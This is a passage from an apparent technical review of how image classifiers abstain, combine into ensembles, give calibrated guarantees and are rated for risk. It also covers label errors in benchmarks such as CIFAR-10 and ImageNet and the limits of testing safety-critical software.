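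The comparison used one network and one random seed, and it did not include an ensemble. When Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times, the deficit of the three-signal score stayed well away from zero, but this does not measure how the result would vary across training runs. The result is a reason to test any combined score against the highest averaged probability before using it.

The counts also give all errors equal weight. The network's most common errors were classifying dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66). Alpizar Santana rated classifying a dog as a cat a very high risk and the reverse a low one, but the published counts do not show how many images of each kind the classifier would have answered.

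### Limits on a selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking. A classifier with an accuracy of a could, with perfect ranking, answer without error up to a coverage of a. At any higher coverage c, its best possible accuracy is a/c. The gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy it actually achieves. For the ten predictions above, the gap at 70% coverage is 14.3 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the sum of five terms limits the gap:

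- Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- The network may be too weak to learn the classes, which produces errors on images that are not ambiguous.
- The confidence score may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- A finite set of test images gives only an estimate of the gap.
- Training may stop short of the best weights, or the images in use may differ from the training images.

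Only the first is beyond a developer's control.

Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order leaves the gap unchanged, because the classifier still answers the same images at each coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes. For example, an image with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 has a highest probability of 0.576, and one with raw scores of 0, −0.1 and −3 has a highest probability of 0.512. Dividing the raw scores by 3 changes these probabilities to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. Such reversals are rare, and in tests on CIFAR-100 with three network designs, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged.

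Calibration still matters, because Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities as much as the least-cost rule does. With unequal costs, recalibration can also change which images have the highest expected cost, since a small probability of a dangerous class may account for most of that cost. The proof covers only equal costs, and Rabanser and Papernot leave unequal costs for later research.

Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap more than any other method in these tests. Averaging changes the ranking because an image on which the members spread their probability drops below one on which they concentrate it. The researchers compared each ensemble with single networks of the same design. An ensemble's advantage might shrink against one larger network, since a larger network alone also narrowed the gap.

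Banerjee and colleagues also got better results with ensembles when they referred doubtful cases to an expert. Neither study reports whether the additional errors that ensembles catch are the harmful ones.

### Classifiers built to reject

Engineers of safety-critical systems often prefer a component that fails by giving no output to one that gives a wrong one. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues apply this idea to image classifiers in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. They fine-tuned several well-known networks on photographs of flowers, food and facial expressions, and made about a fifth of the test images unfamiliar by rotating them, adding noise or making other changes.

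One design has a second network examine each image before the main one classifies it. Another rejects any answer with a probability below 0.8. Averaged over the three collections, with DenseNet121 as the main network, they gave:

| Check | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rejected | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network examines the image | 78.7% | 18.1% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
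| Probability of at least 0.8 | 62.2% | 5.1% | 32.7% | 7.6% |

The probability check removed many more errors than the first check, but it also rejected many correct answers. It raised the rejection rate by 29.5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the additional rejections prevented errors.

Khokhar and colleagues also combined classifiers that already had such checks. In a vote, the system answers only if enough members give the same label. In a recovery block, a second classifier tries if the first one rejects the image, then a third, and so on until one is confident. Voting left the fewest errors of all the designs but needlessly rejected many images. Recovery blocks answered more images but let more errors through, as expected, because a single overconfident classifier anywhere in the sequence can cause a wrong answer.

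A cascade sends doubtful images to a specialist network instead of to a person. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) builds one for an insurance scheme in Kenya in which farmers photograph their maize. If the system misses damage, a farmer with real losses gets no payment, whereas a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. A small network first decides whether the plants look damaged, and a second then diagnoses the damage.

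With a threshold of 0.5, the first network caught 97.4% of the damaged plots, and 13.2% of the images did not have to go to the second network. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increased that share of images to 22.6%, but the first network then caught only 92.9% of the damaged plots, below the researchers' target of 95%. At the chosen setting, the cascade missed up to 54% fewer damaged plots than a single network.

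The second network receives only what the first one passes on, so the remaining 2.6% of damaged plots are not checked again. Hagbe and colleagues also report that the diagnoses stayed stable when they degraded the first network's input, but they gave the second network clean versions of the same images. If a farmer's phone took a blurred photograph, both networks would receive the blurred version.

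### Answers with several labels

A classifier that can't decide between 20 and 30 may still be sure that the sign isn't a 130. It can then give a set of labels, which keeps information that abstention throws away. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, by Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes a common way to score such answers. A set that leaves out the true label scores zero. A set of n labels that contains it scores

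(α + (1 − α)/n) / n

so a correct single label always scores 1. With α = 1.6, a correct set of two scores 0.65 and a correct set of three scores 0.47. A larger α is more favourable to sets.

The speed-sign ensemble described at the start had averaged probabilities of 0.57 for "30", 0.37 for "20" and 0.07 for "130". The single label "30" has an expected score of 0.57. The set of "20" and "30" contains the true label with probability 0.93, so its expected score is 0.65 × 0.93 = 0.61, which is higher than the single label's. The set of all three labels has an expected score of 0.47.

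Finding the best set is quick because a set's score depends only on its size and on whether it contains the true label. The best set of any given size therefore holds the most probable labels, so with ten classes a program has to compare ten sets instead of 1,023. Tran and colleagues extend the scores to unequal rewards while keeping the search efficient. Their ensemble members are random variations of one trained network, which avoids training several. The program merges the members' probabilities into one distribution before picking the set.

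A self-driving car can use a set of possible labels if one action is safe for all of them. Driving at 20 is legal whether the speed limit is 20 or 30, and braking is safe enough whether the object is a pedestrian or a shadow. A radiologist could use a set of two diagnoses that require the same scan. If the labels require incompatible actions, the set is no more useful than an abstention.

### Guarantees from a calibration sample

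A threshold that gives a 1% error rate on one set of images may do worse on another by chance alone. Several methods use a separate calibration sample of labelled images to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeated halving. For each threshold they try, they count the m calibration images answered and the e errors among them. They then find the error rate b at which e or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability:

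Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ / k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from m, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and k is the number of thresholds tried. If b is below the target, the search tries to answer more images, and otherwise fewer. With about 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.001, the results on about 5,000 other images were:

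| Target error rate | Coverage | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Gogulapati used the same kind of bound with at most 1,000 calibration images. For a 5% target, the entropy score gave a coverage of only 84.8% on the test images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. The networks had similar accuracy, so the smaller sample and a coarser list of thresholds probably explain most of the difference. With 250 calibration images, entropy still gave a coverage of 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-signal score met the target, so every image was rejected.

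Testing many rules also raises the upper bound on the error rate. The chosen entropy threshold made 15 errors on 846 calibration images, or 1.8%. If that threshold had been fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound would be about 2.7%. Gogulapati's bound was 4.03% because it had to hold for 315 rules at once.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates and colleagues introduced, offer a similar guarantee for sets of labels. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) explain in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* that the classifier adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a level β. For the speed-sign ensemble, β = 0.9 gives the set of 20 and 30, and β = 0.95 gives all three labels. A calibration sample then determines the smallest β for which, with high confidence, the sets omit the true label on no more than, say, 5% of images.

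The original method needs the whole calibration sample before the system goes into use. Xu and colleagues adapt it to labels that arrive one at a time by placing an imaginary bet against each β, with a starting stake of 1 unit. For a 5% limit, one possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.025 when the set contains the true label (a hit) and by 0.525 when it doesn't (a miss). If the true miss rate is 5% or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With no misses, the stake reaches 20 after 122 hits, and each miss cancels about 26 hits. Developers can check the stake as often as they like without weakening the guarantee.

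Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, makes a weaker promise but needs less caution. It limits the average risk over all the calibration samples that might have arisen, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a setting that exceeds the limit. With n calibration images, an average loss of r on them and a largest possible loss of B, it accepts a setting if

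(n × r + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

For 1,000 images and a 5% target, the formula allows 49 misses. A guarantee that holds with 95% confidence allows about 38. The formula also works with a cost matrix, but assigning a high cost to severe errors makes B large. If a missed pedestrian has a cost of 100, the formula can't guarantee an expected cost below about 0.1, even with a perfect result on 1,000 images.

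The method requires a loss that never rises as the classifier becomes more cautious. Generalised risk meets this requirement because classifying fewer images can't add an error. Selective risk doesn't, since in the table of ten predictions it rises from 14.3% to 25% when coverage falls from 70% to 40%.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration images and the images in use come from the same source in the same proportions. Suppose 95% of the calibration images show daylight and 5% show night, and the ensemble gets 2% of its daylight answers and 60% of its night answers wrong. If coverage is the same in both, the overall error rate is 4.9%, which meets a 5% target. But in a car that drives only at night, the ensemble would get about 60% of its answers wrong.

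Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital that had supplied no training images. As the degradation became more severe, the classifiers fell further behind a perfect ranking and gave more wrong answers with high confidence. A confidence threshold therefore gives drivers and doctors less protection when conditions change, which is when they most need it.

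### What happens after an abstention

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to abstaining, but the actual cost depends on what takes over. In the earlier car example, the second check cost 0.5. If that check is a distracted driver who misses 10% of pedestrians, abstaining costs 0.5 + 10p, where p is the probability that a pedestrian is present. The car should then hand over only when p is between about 0.006 and 0.045, compared with 0.005 to 0.5 for a perfect backup. At p = 0.2, for example, the car should now brake instead of asking the driver.

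Whether a system can decline to answer also depends on how much time it has. Khokhar and colleagues point out that rejecting a reading of a traffic sign is acceptable if the car recognises the sign early enough afterwards. A train can stop when a component repeatedly gives no answer, but an aircraft can't, so it needs another way to keep flying. A classifier may also decline to answer more often for some groups of people than for others. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

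Even a perfect backup cannot correct the ensemble's confident errors, because it never receives those images. In tests by Khokhar and colleagues, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3 each answered only when its probability was at least 0.8, and they were wrong on 5.1% and 6.5% of all images. They were both wrong on the same images about 4% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their errors had been independent. InceptionV3 was therefore also confidently wrong on about four fifths of the images that DenseNet121 got confidently wrong.

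When members tend to fail on the same images, requiring unanimity can raise the error rate among the answers. In the earlier example of three members with 10% error each, all three failed together on 5% of images, and a majority vote was wrong on 5.8%. If the ensemble answers only when all three agree, and members that fail together choose the same wrong label, it rejects 14% of the images. The majority vote would have labelled about 95% of those correctly. The error rate among the remaining answers is still 5.8%, and is slightly higher than the vote's before rounding.

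To catch such errors, the system needs a source of information that doesn't fail on the same images, and it has to check that source even when the ensemble is confident. For example, a digital map could show that a residential street has a limit of 30 when every network reads its sign as 130.

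## What image benchmarks represent and leave out

Developers can use any suitable collection of labelled images to measure how often an ensemble confuses two classes. To judge how much harm the confusion does, they also need to know what the classifier is for. CIFAR-10 has no stated use, so every judgement of harm in the York results for that dataset comes from outside the data.

### Where the harm comes from

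CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. According to Barz and Denzler's *Do we train on test data?* (2019), they come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures that its makers gathered through web searches and shrank to that size. CIFAR-10 has as many ships as cars, although drivers see far more cars. It has no class for pedestrians, bicycles or an empty road.

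Alpizar Santana supplied the missing context by imagining a car trip, for which he rated the impact of misclassifying a dog as a cat as very high because of possible legal consequences. He calls the ratings examples and accepts that others could reasonably choose different ones.

If an expert gave that one error a low impact, its risk rating would fall from 4.72 to 2.72, below the accepted level of 3. This would remove the largest concern and lower the ordinary networks' residual risk from 4.84 to 3.12 without a change in any network.

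Traffic signs are a better basis for such ratings because the numbers on them give the errors a natural order. Alpizar Santana gives a high impact rating to misreading 100 as 120 and a low one to misreading 120 as 100. But misreading 120 as 30 gets a very high rating, presumably because a car that slows to 30 on a fast road endangers the traffic behind it.

The York class for all other signs combines 36 of the original classes, including prohibitions and danger warnings, so a network that mistakes a prohibition for a danger warning is not recorded as making an error.

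With medical images, it is also obvious which errors do more harm, since missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But the labels don't record how much worse, so Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates had to choose their penalties themselves.

A simulation can count bad outcomes instead of rating errors. In another experiment, Alpizar Santana had a simulated vehicle switch between object-detection ensembles as it moved between regions. Switching led to fewer crashes and more correct choices of speed. These counts depend on how realistic the simulated roads are, but they include the effects of what the vehicle does after a wrong label.

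### Duplicates and wrong labels

Some test images also appear, slightly altered, among the training images. Barz and Denzler used a network to find the closest training image to each CIFAR test image, then checked the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set and 39 with duplicates elsewhere in the test set. Together these make up 3.25% of the test images. The share was about 10% on CIFAR-100. Most pairs came from the same photograph, with changes such as a shift in colour or position.

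A network can label test images from memory if they have duplicates in the training set. One network misclassified 5.3% of all CIFAR-10 test images but none of those with duplicates. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test images with new ones to create ciFAIR. The error rates of six network designs were an average of 0.41 percentage points higher on ciFAIR, and their ranking stayed the same except that two designs with almost equal scores swapped places.

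The effect on a comparison of class pairs could be larger, because the duplicates include 59 frogs but only 11 cats. The original test therefore overstates networks' accuracy more on frogs than on cats.

Other researchers found even smaller effects on overall accuracy. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from several test sets barely changed the results of networks trained on much larger collections. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found exact copies of 797 ImageNet validation images in the training set, each with a different label. A ResNet-50 network retrained without the copies still had an accuracy of 76.0%.

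Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Of 275 flagged CIFAR-10 images, 54 had wrong labels, or 0.54% of the test set. For 32 of the 54, most workers could not agree on any answer, perhaps because 32×32-pixel images show so little detail.

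On ImageNet, the same procedure found 2,916 wrong labels, or 5.83% of the validation images. That figure leaves out any wrong label the algorithm didn't flag. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show none from any of the 1,000 classes. Their new labels, called ReImageNet, allow several correct classes per image and mark where each object is.

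*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) also distinguishes missing labels from wrong ones. If a picture shows two objects but has a label for only one, a network that predicts the other may be correct but still be marked wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not change the ranking of networks, but that larger networks tended to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. Results with the new ImageNet labels are consistent with the second finding. EVA-02 was the most accurate of ten models by the original labels, but on 2,763 images that each show one class and were originally mislabelled, it gave the corrected answer least often, 35.6% of the time.

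Wrong labels also distort evidence of shared failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that a group of 66 conventionally trained classifiers all got wrong. Among those for which the new labels gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong original label, and only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single class. So when every member of an ensemble seems to fail on the same image, developers should check the label before concluding that the members share a weakness.

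Wrong labels matter more when the networks are more accurate. Guo counts a CIFAR-10 label as wrong if it differs from the most common of about 50 human votes, which is true of 80 of the 10,000 test images. The York networks made roughly 2,000 errors per 10,000 images, so wrong labels could account for at most 4% of them. A network with 98.4% accuracy has only 160 recorded errors, and up to half of those could be correct classifications of mislabelled images.

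Wrong labels probably affect similar classes most. Northcutt and colleagues note that people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Some recorded cases of a classifier mistaking a dog for a cat may therefore be cats that somebody labelled as dogs, and a developer who trains specialists to reduce that error would partly be responding to labelling mistakes.

### The same test with new images

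After years of research on the same test images, good scores might reflect choices that happen to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew pictures from the original sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could. The CIFAR-10 results included:

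| Method | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 times |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 2.3 times |
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 times |

On new ImageNet test images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The networks' ranking hardly changed in either case, and the better networks lost fewer points. If researchers had merely adapted their networks to the old test images, the most recent and most heavily tuned ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for the new ImageNet test, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

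This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only wants to pick the better of two networks. The York method also needs accurate error rates, because it compares each one with fixed thresholds. Suppose an error with the top ratings for frequency and impact occurs on 2% of a class's images. Its risk rating is 2.67, below the accepted level of 3. If the error rate doubles to 4% on new images, the rating rises to 3.75 and the error becomes a concern.

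Doubling is a realistic assumption for networks of this quality. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 results is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 percentage points

For an accuracy of 84.2%, about that of York's best ensemble on held-out images, it predicts 69.6%. The error rate would nearly double, from 15.8% to 30.4%. Errors would not double for every pair of classes, and those that increased most could be harmless or dangerous.

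### What strong networks leave to measure

The individual York networks had an average F1 score of about 0.79 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 79%. York's ten-member ensemble scored 0.842, which is lower than the 85.6% that Recht and colleagues measured for random features, the best approach before convolutional networks. The best network they tested had reached 98.4% by 2019.

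A method that reduces harmful errors in weak networks may do less for strong ones. On 5,000 test images, the ordinary York networks made about 1,025 errors, an average of about 11 for each of the 90 possible class pairs. A network with 98.4% accuracy would make 80 errors, fewer than one per pair. If its errors were distributed the same way, it would misclassify about 5 of 500 dogs as cats, compared with 66 for the ordinary York networks.

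Under the York thresholds, the rating for that error would drop to about 2.02, and no class pair would exceed the accepted level of 3, so there would be no error to train a specialist against. Developers could use narrower bands, as Alpizar Santana did for the signs, where ordinary networks already averaged an F1 score of 0.98. But one extra error among 500 dogs changes the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, so a rating with very narrow bands would depend on one or two pictures.

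A strong network's errors may also be of a different kind. A weak network probably makes many errors that vary between training runs, which an ensemble can remove. A larger share of a strong network's errors comes from ambiguous pictures and wrong labels, and specialists can do little about either.

Classifiers still make more errors on ImageNet, but the errors are spread over far more class pairs. ImageNet has 999,000 possible class pairs, so even thousands of errors leave most pairs with none. In the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 had the highest accuracy on the original labels, at 91.33%. Its accuracy on the new labels was 91.38%, excluding images with no valid class.

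Vasudevan and colleagues examined those errors using a large vision transformer and 20,000 ImageNet images for which experts had already approved several answers per image where appropriate. The network made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers checked them, searched the web for evidence, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They found that only 378 were real mistakes.

The reviewers rated 155 of the real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. Mistaking a lump of dough for a jigsaw puzzle was major, while mistaking a kuvasz (a white sheepdog) for a Great Pyrenees was minor. The ratings describe how obvious a mistake is, not how much harm it does. The mistake about the dough is harmless, but mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless lookalike would count as minor even though it could be fatal.

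In the review, most confused class pairs occurred only once or twice, and the two most common occurred five times each. A method that trains a separate group of networks for each dangerous pair would therefore need far more images to identify those pairs, or would have to group pairs by the kind of harm that confusing them causes.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Robustness benchmarks imitate difficult conditions, such as a dirty road camera or driving at night, by altering existing test pictures or collecting new ones of the same classes. ImageNet-C alters pictures, for example by adding noise or blur at several strengths, and keeps their labels. Among the new collections, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified.

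Altered pictures keep the wrong labels of the originals, and new collections can add their own. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels in ImageNet-A are wrong, using images on which two dissimilar models gave the same answer. For such images in ImageNet, limited to the classes in ImageNet-A, the shared answer was wrong 2.6% of the time according to the corrected labels. For such images in ImageNet-A, it was wrong 14.8% of the time according to that dataset's own labels. They attribute the difference to bad labels and estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, or 5.8%, are mislabeled.

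This minimum holds only if two models that agree are no more likely to both be wrong on strange pictures than on ordinary ones, and the evidence on shared failures suggests they are more likely to be. In this case, though, a human check supports the estimate. The annotator in Guo's study judged 10% of a sample of ImageNet-A labels to be wrong.

Guo also found that selecting more strictly for pictures that classifiers fail on raises the share with wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and by the new labels, none of the answers it accepts is correct for 32% of its ImageNet pictures. Someone would need to check every label in a safety test built from an ensemble's apparent dangerous failures.

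The new ImageNet labels mark 410 single-class pictures in which the object is a toy, a drawing or another imitation, so accuracy on these unfamiliar images can be measured separately. EfficientNetV2, a conventionally trained network, was 9.8 percentage points less accurate on them than on single-class pictures in general. The drop was 4.2 points for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, though GPT-5.4 was less accurate overall. For a car's image classifier, the equivalent might be a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus.

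Abe and colleagues found that ensembles usually do better than their members on unfamiliar images, but only about as well as equally accurate single networks. Training members on different data may help more than training them from different random seeds. Vasudevan and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained on larger and more varied datasets made more varied mistakes, and combining them produced more accurate ensembles.

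Accuracy on corrupted images is no better a measure of harm than accuracy on clean images. Alpizar Santana only shifted and rotated the signs in his final test, so the results don't show how the risk ratings would change in rain or darkness.

### Whether a risk score measures more than accuracy

In each York experiment, the ensembles with more members were generally both more accurate and less risky. Residual risk might therefore measure little beyond accuracy. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raise this problem for benchmarks meant to measure the safety of AI models. They score many models for general capability and check how closely those scores correlate with scores on a safety benchmark. If the correlation is strong, developers can report progress on safety when they have only made a more capable model.

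The held-out CIFAR-10 results from York allow a rough version of this check. The table covers only the nine original concerns, with an accepted level of 3, so that ensembles from both searches can be compared. The error counts are again converted from the risk ratings.

| Classifier | F1 score | Residual risk | Errors in the nine concerns, per 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, average | 0.791 | 4.84 | 219 |
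| Search over 9 concerns, 2 members | 0.810 | 3.61 | 150 |
| Search over 9 concerns, 5 members | 0.833 | 2.51 | 128 |
| Search over 9 concerns, 10 members | 0.842 | 2.30 | 119 |
| Search over 21 concerns, 2 members | 0.786 | 2.87 | 116 |
| Search over 21 concerns, 5 members | 0.824 | 2.44 | 112 |
| Search over 21 concerns, 10 members | 0.838 | 2.40 | 102 |

Across the six ensembles, residual risk follows the F1 score more closely than it follows the harmful errors it is meant to represent. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the ensembles in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is 0.89 between low residual risk and a high F1 score, but 0.54 between low residual risk and few harmful errors. Between a high F1 score and few harmful errors, it is only 0.2.

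The likely reason is the cut-off at the accepted level. The search over 21 concerns used a stricter level of 2 and kept reducing errors that are not counted at the table's level of 3. But there are only six ensembles, and some that are adjacent in the ranking differ by only three or four errors, so these correlations could easily change with other test images.

A high correlation with accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, either. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a second, more accurate network, they found 249 real mistakes, down from 378 for the first, and about 89 major ones, down from 155. Anyone who relied on the second network would benefit from this improvement whether or not its developers had aimed at major mistakes.

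A low correlation with overall accuracy does not prove that a score measures something useful. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made major mistakes. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of them right. The images are few and were chosen because particular networks failed on them, so the scores can differ from overall accuracy for reasons unrelated to safety.

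*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two broader tests, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 AI benchmarks. Measures of the same quality should agree with one another, and measures of different qualities should agree less. By these tests, residual risk should agree more with expected cost than with accuracy. The earlier example of two classifiers with errors on dogs and lorries shows that residual risk can disagree with expected cost even when the experts rate both errors as equally harmful.

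Comparing classifiers with nearly equal accuracy avoids much of the problem. The two-member ensemble from the search over 21 concerns had an F1 score of 0.786, slightly below the ordinary networks' average of 0.791, yet it made 116 errors in the nine concerns compared with their 219, a difference that accuracy can't explain. Both made roughly the same number of errors overall, so the ensemble must have made about a hundred more errors in other class pairs. Judging whether that would make a car safer requires impact ratings, which more than half of the class pairs don't have.

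## From a test result to a claim about safety

On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the ten-member York ensemble had a residual risk of 2.295, compared with 4.84 for the ordinary networks. Anyone who concludes from this that the ensemble would make a car safer also assumes that the test measured the error rates accurately enough, that the test images resemble what the car's camera will see, that the experts rated the harms correctly, and that a wrong label leads to the harm the experts had in mind.

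### How closely 500 images fix an error rate

The ensemble misread about 5.8% of the held-out dogs as cats, or 29 of roughly 500 dogs. Another 500 dogs from the same source would give a somewhat different count. The thesis prints no margins of error, but a standard formula for proportions (the Wilson interval) supplies them, and the York tables then turn each end of the interval into a rating:

| Error | Errors in about 500 images | 95% interval for the rate | Printed risk | Risk across the interval |
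|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog read as cat | 29 | 4.1% to 8.2% | 4.2 | 3.8 to 4.5 |
| Dog read as deer | 20 | 2.6% to 6.1% | 3.75 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
| Lorry read as car | 13 | 1.5% to 4.4% | 3.1 | 2.4 to 3.9 |

The interval for dogs read as cats overlaps three of the York bands (medium, high and very high). The interval for lorries is narrower, but the risk scale is steepest there, so the rating is less certain. With an accepted level of 3, the test can't show whether misread lorries are still a risk concern.

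The total of 2.295 has a standard error of about 0.6, by a rough calculation, from the random choice of test images. The fall from 4.84 is too large for that choice to explain, so the ensemble very probably has a lower residual risk on images of this kind than an average network. This standard error doesn't include how much the result would change if Alpizar Santana trained new networks or ran the search again.

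### Errors that never appear in the test

A test can also find no errors of a given kind. If a classifier makes that kind of error on a fraction p of images, the probability of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding none supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n.

In the final test on German signs, the ten-member ensemble trained on 11 concerns never misread a 120 km/h sign as 70, and this error has a rating of 1 in the York tables. The test had about 595 images per class, but Alpizar Santana made them by shifting and rotating 100 original signs per class, and six altered copies of one photograph provide little more evidence than the photograph itself. With only 100 independent signs, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, rather than the 0.5% that 595 independent images would give. Three percent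 is the top of the "very high" band for signs, and an error rate just below it would have a rating of almost 5, so the test result is compatible with nearly the whole range of ratings.

The bound also covers only one class pair. For the bounds on all 56 pairs of sign classes to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, each has to rise from 3/n to about 7/n. The bound is looser still within a single operating condition. If a test on 3,000 images spread evenly over ten kinds of weather and light finds no errors, it bounds the overall error rate at 0.1%, but the rate in each condition only at 1%.

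The number of error-free images needed grows quickly as the claim becomes stronger:

| Claimed limit on the error rate | Independent images of the true class, with no such error |
|---|---|
| 1% (the "very low" band for CIFAR-10) | 300 |
| 0.2% (the "very low" band for signs) | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

A single error in the last of these tests would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million images. Even 3 million images of one class is more than twice the size of the usual ImageNet training set, which covers 1,000 classes. Checking the labels of those 3 million images at ten seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours.

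One error in a million images may still be too many. A car whose camera takes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If one image in a million led to a dangerous error and the errors were independent, the car would make one on average about every 28 hours. But successive images of the same sign are not independent. Waiting for several images to agree can filter out a momentary error, but it doesn't help when the network misclassifies a dirty sign in every image.

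### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers of flight-control software faced this problem earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies side by side would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

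Testing faster than real time helps mainly when a system makes decisions infrequently. For the same target and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but 1.14 million years for one that receives ten a second. They add that testers must check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For an image classifier, this means collecting and labelling pictures.

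Developers could also repair each fault they find and project the improvement forwards. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. Assuming that the failure rate would keep falling along the same trend, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. That assumption is harder to defend for a neural network. A programmer may repair a fault by changing a few lines, whereas retraining can change every weight and introduce errors that the old network didn't make.

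Other specialists in software reliability reached similar conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers did not usually supply a rigorous demonstration of dependability for software in the most critical roles. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Bishop accepted in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but said that in practice this limit is not low enough for systems such as avionics.

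### Combining a test with earlier evidence

An assessor may know something about a classifier before the test, for example from earlier versions or from how its developers worked. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. However, it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and few assessors could justify one.

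Salako adapts a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for a single number. The assessor states μ, the probability, judged before the test, of the result that the test then gave. The method considers every prior distribution consistent with μ and reports the one with the worst conclusion. After n images without an error, the highest possible value of the expected error rate is

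u = 1 − μ^(1/n)

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 images. If the assessor had given this result a 50% chance before the test, μ is 0.5 and u is 0.07%. If the assessor had given it a 5% chance, μ is 0.05 and u is 0.3%, the same as the 3/n bound.

A complete prior can give a much more optimistic answer. An assessor who considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely gives the clean test a probability μ of 1/1,001. Ordinary Bayesian inference gives an expected error rate of about 0.1%. With the worst prior that has the same μ, the expected error rate is 0.69%, nearly seven times as high. Most of the reassurance from the 0.1% figure therefore comes from the shape of the prior, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

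The method also gives a lower bound on the probability that the classifier makes no errors on future images. With μ = 0.5, the bound is 50% for the next 1,000 images but only about 0.1% for the next 10,000.

If the test contains k errors, the assessor solves

uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = μ

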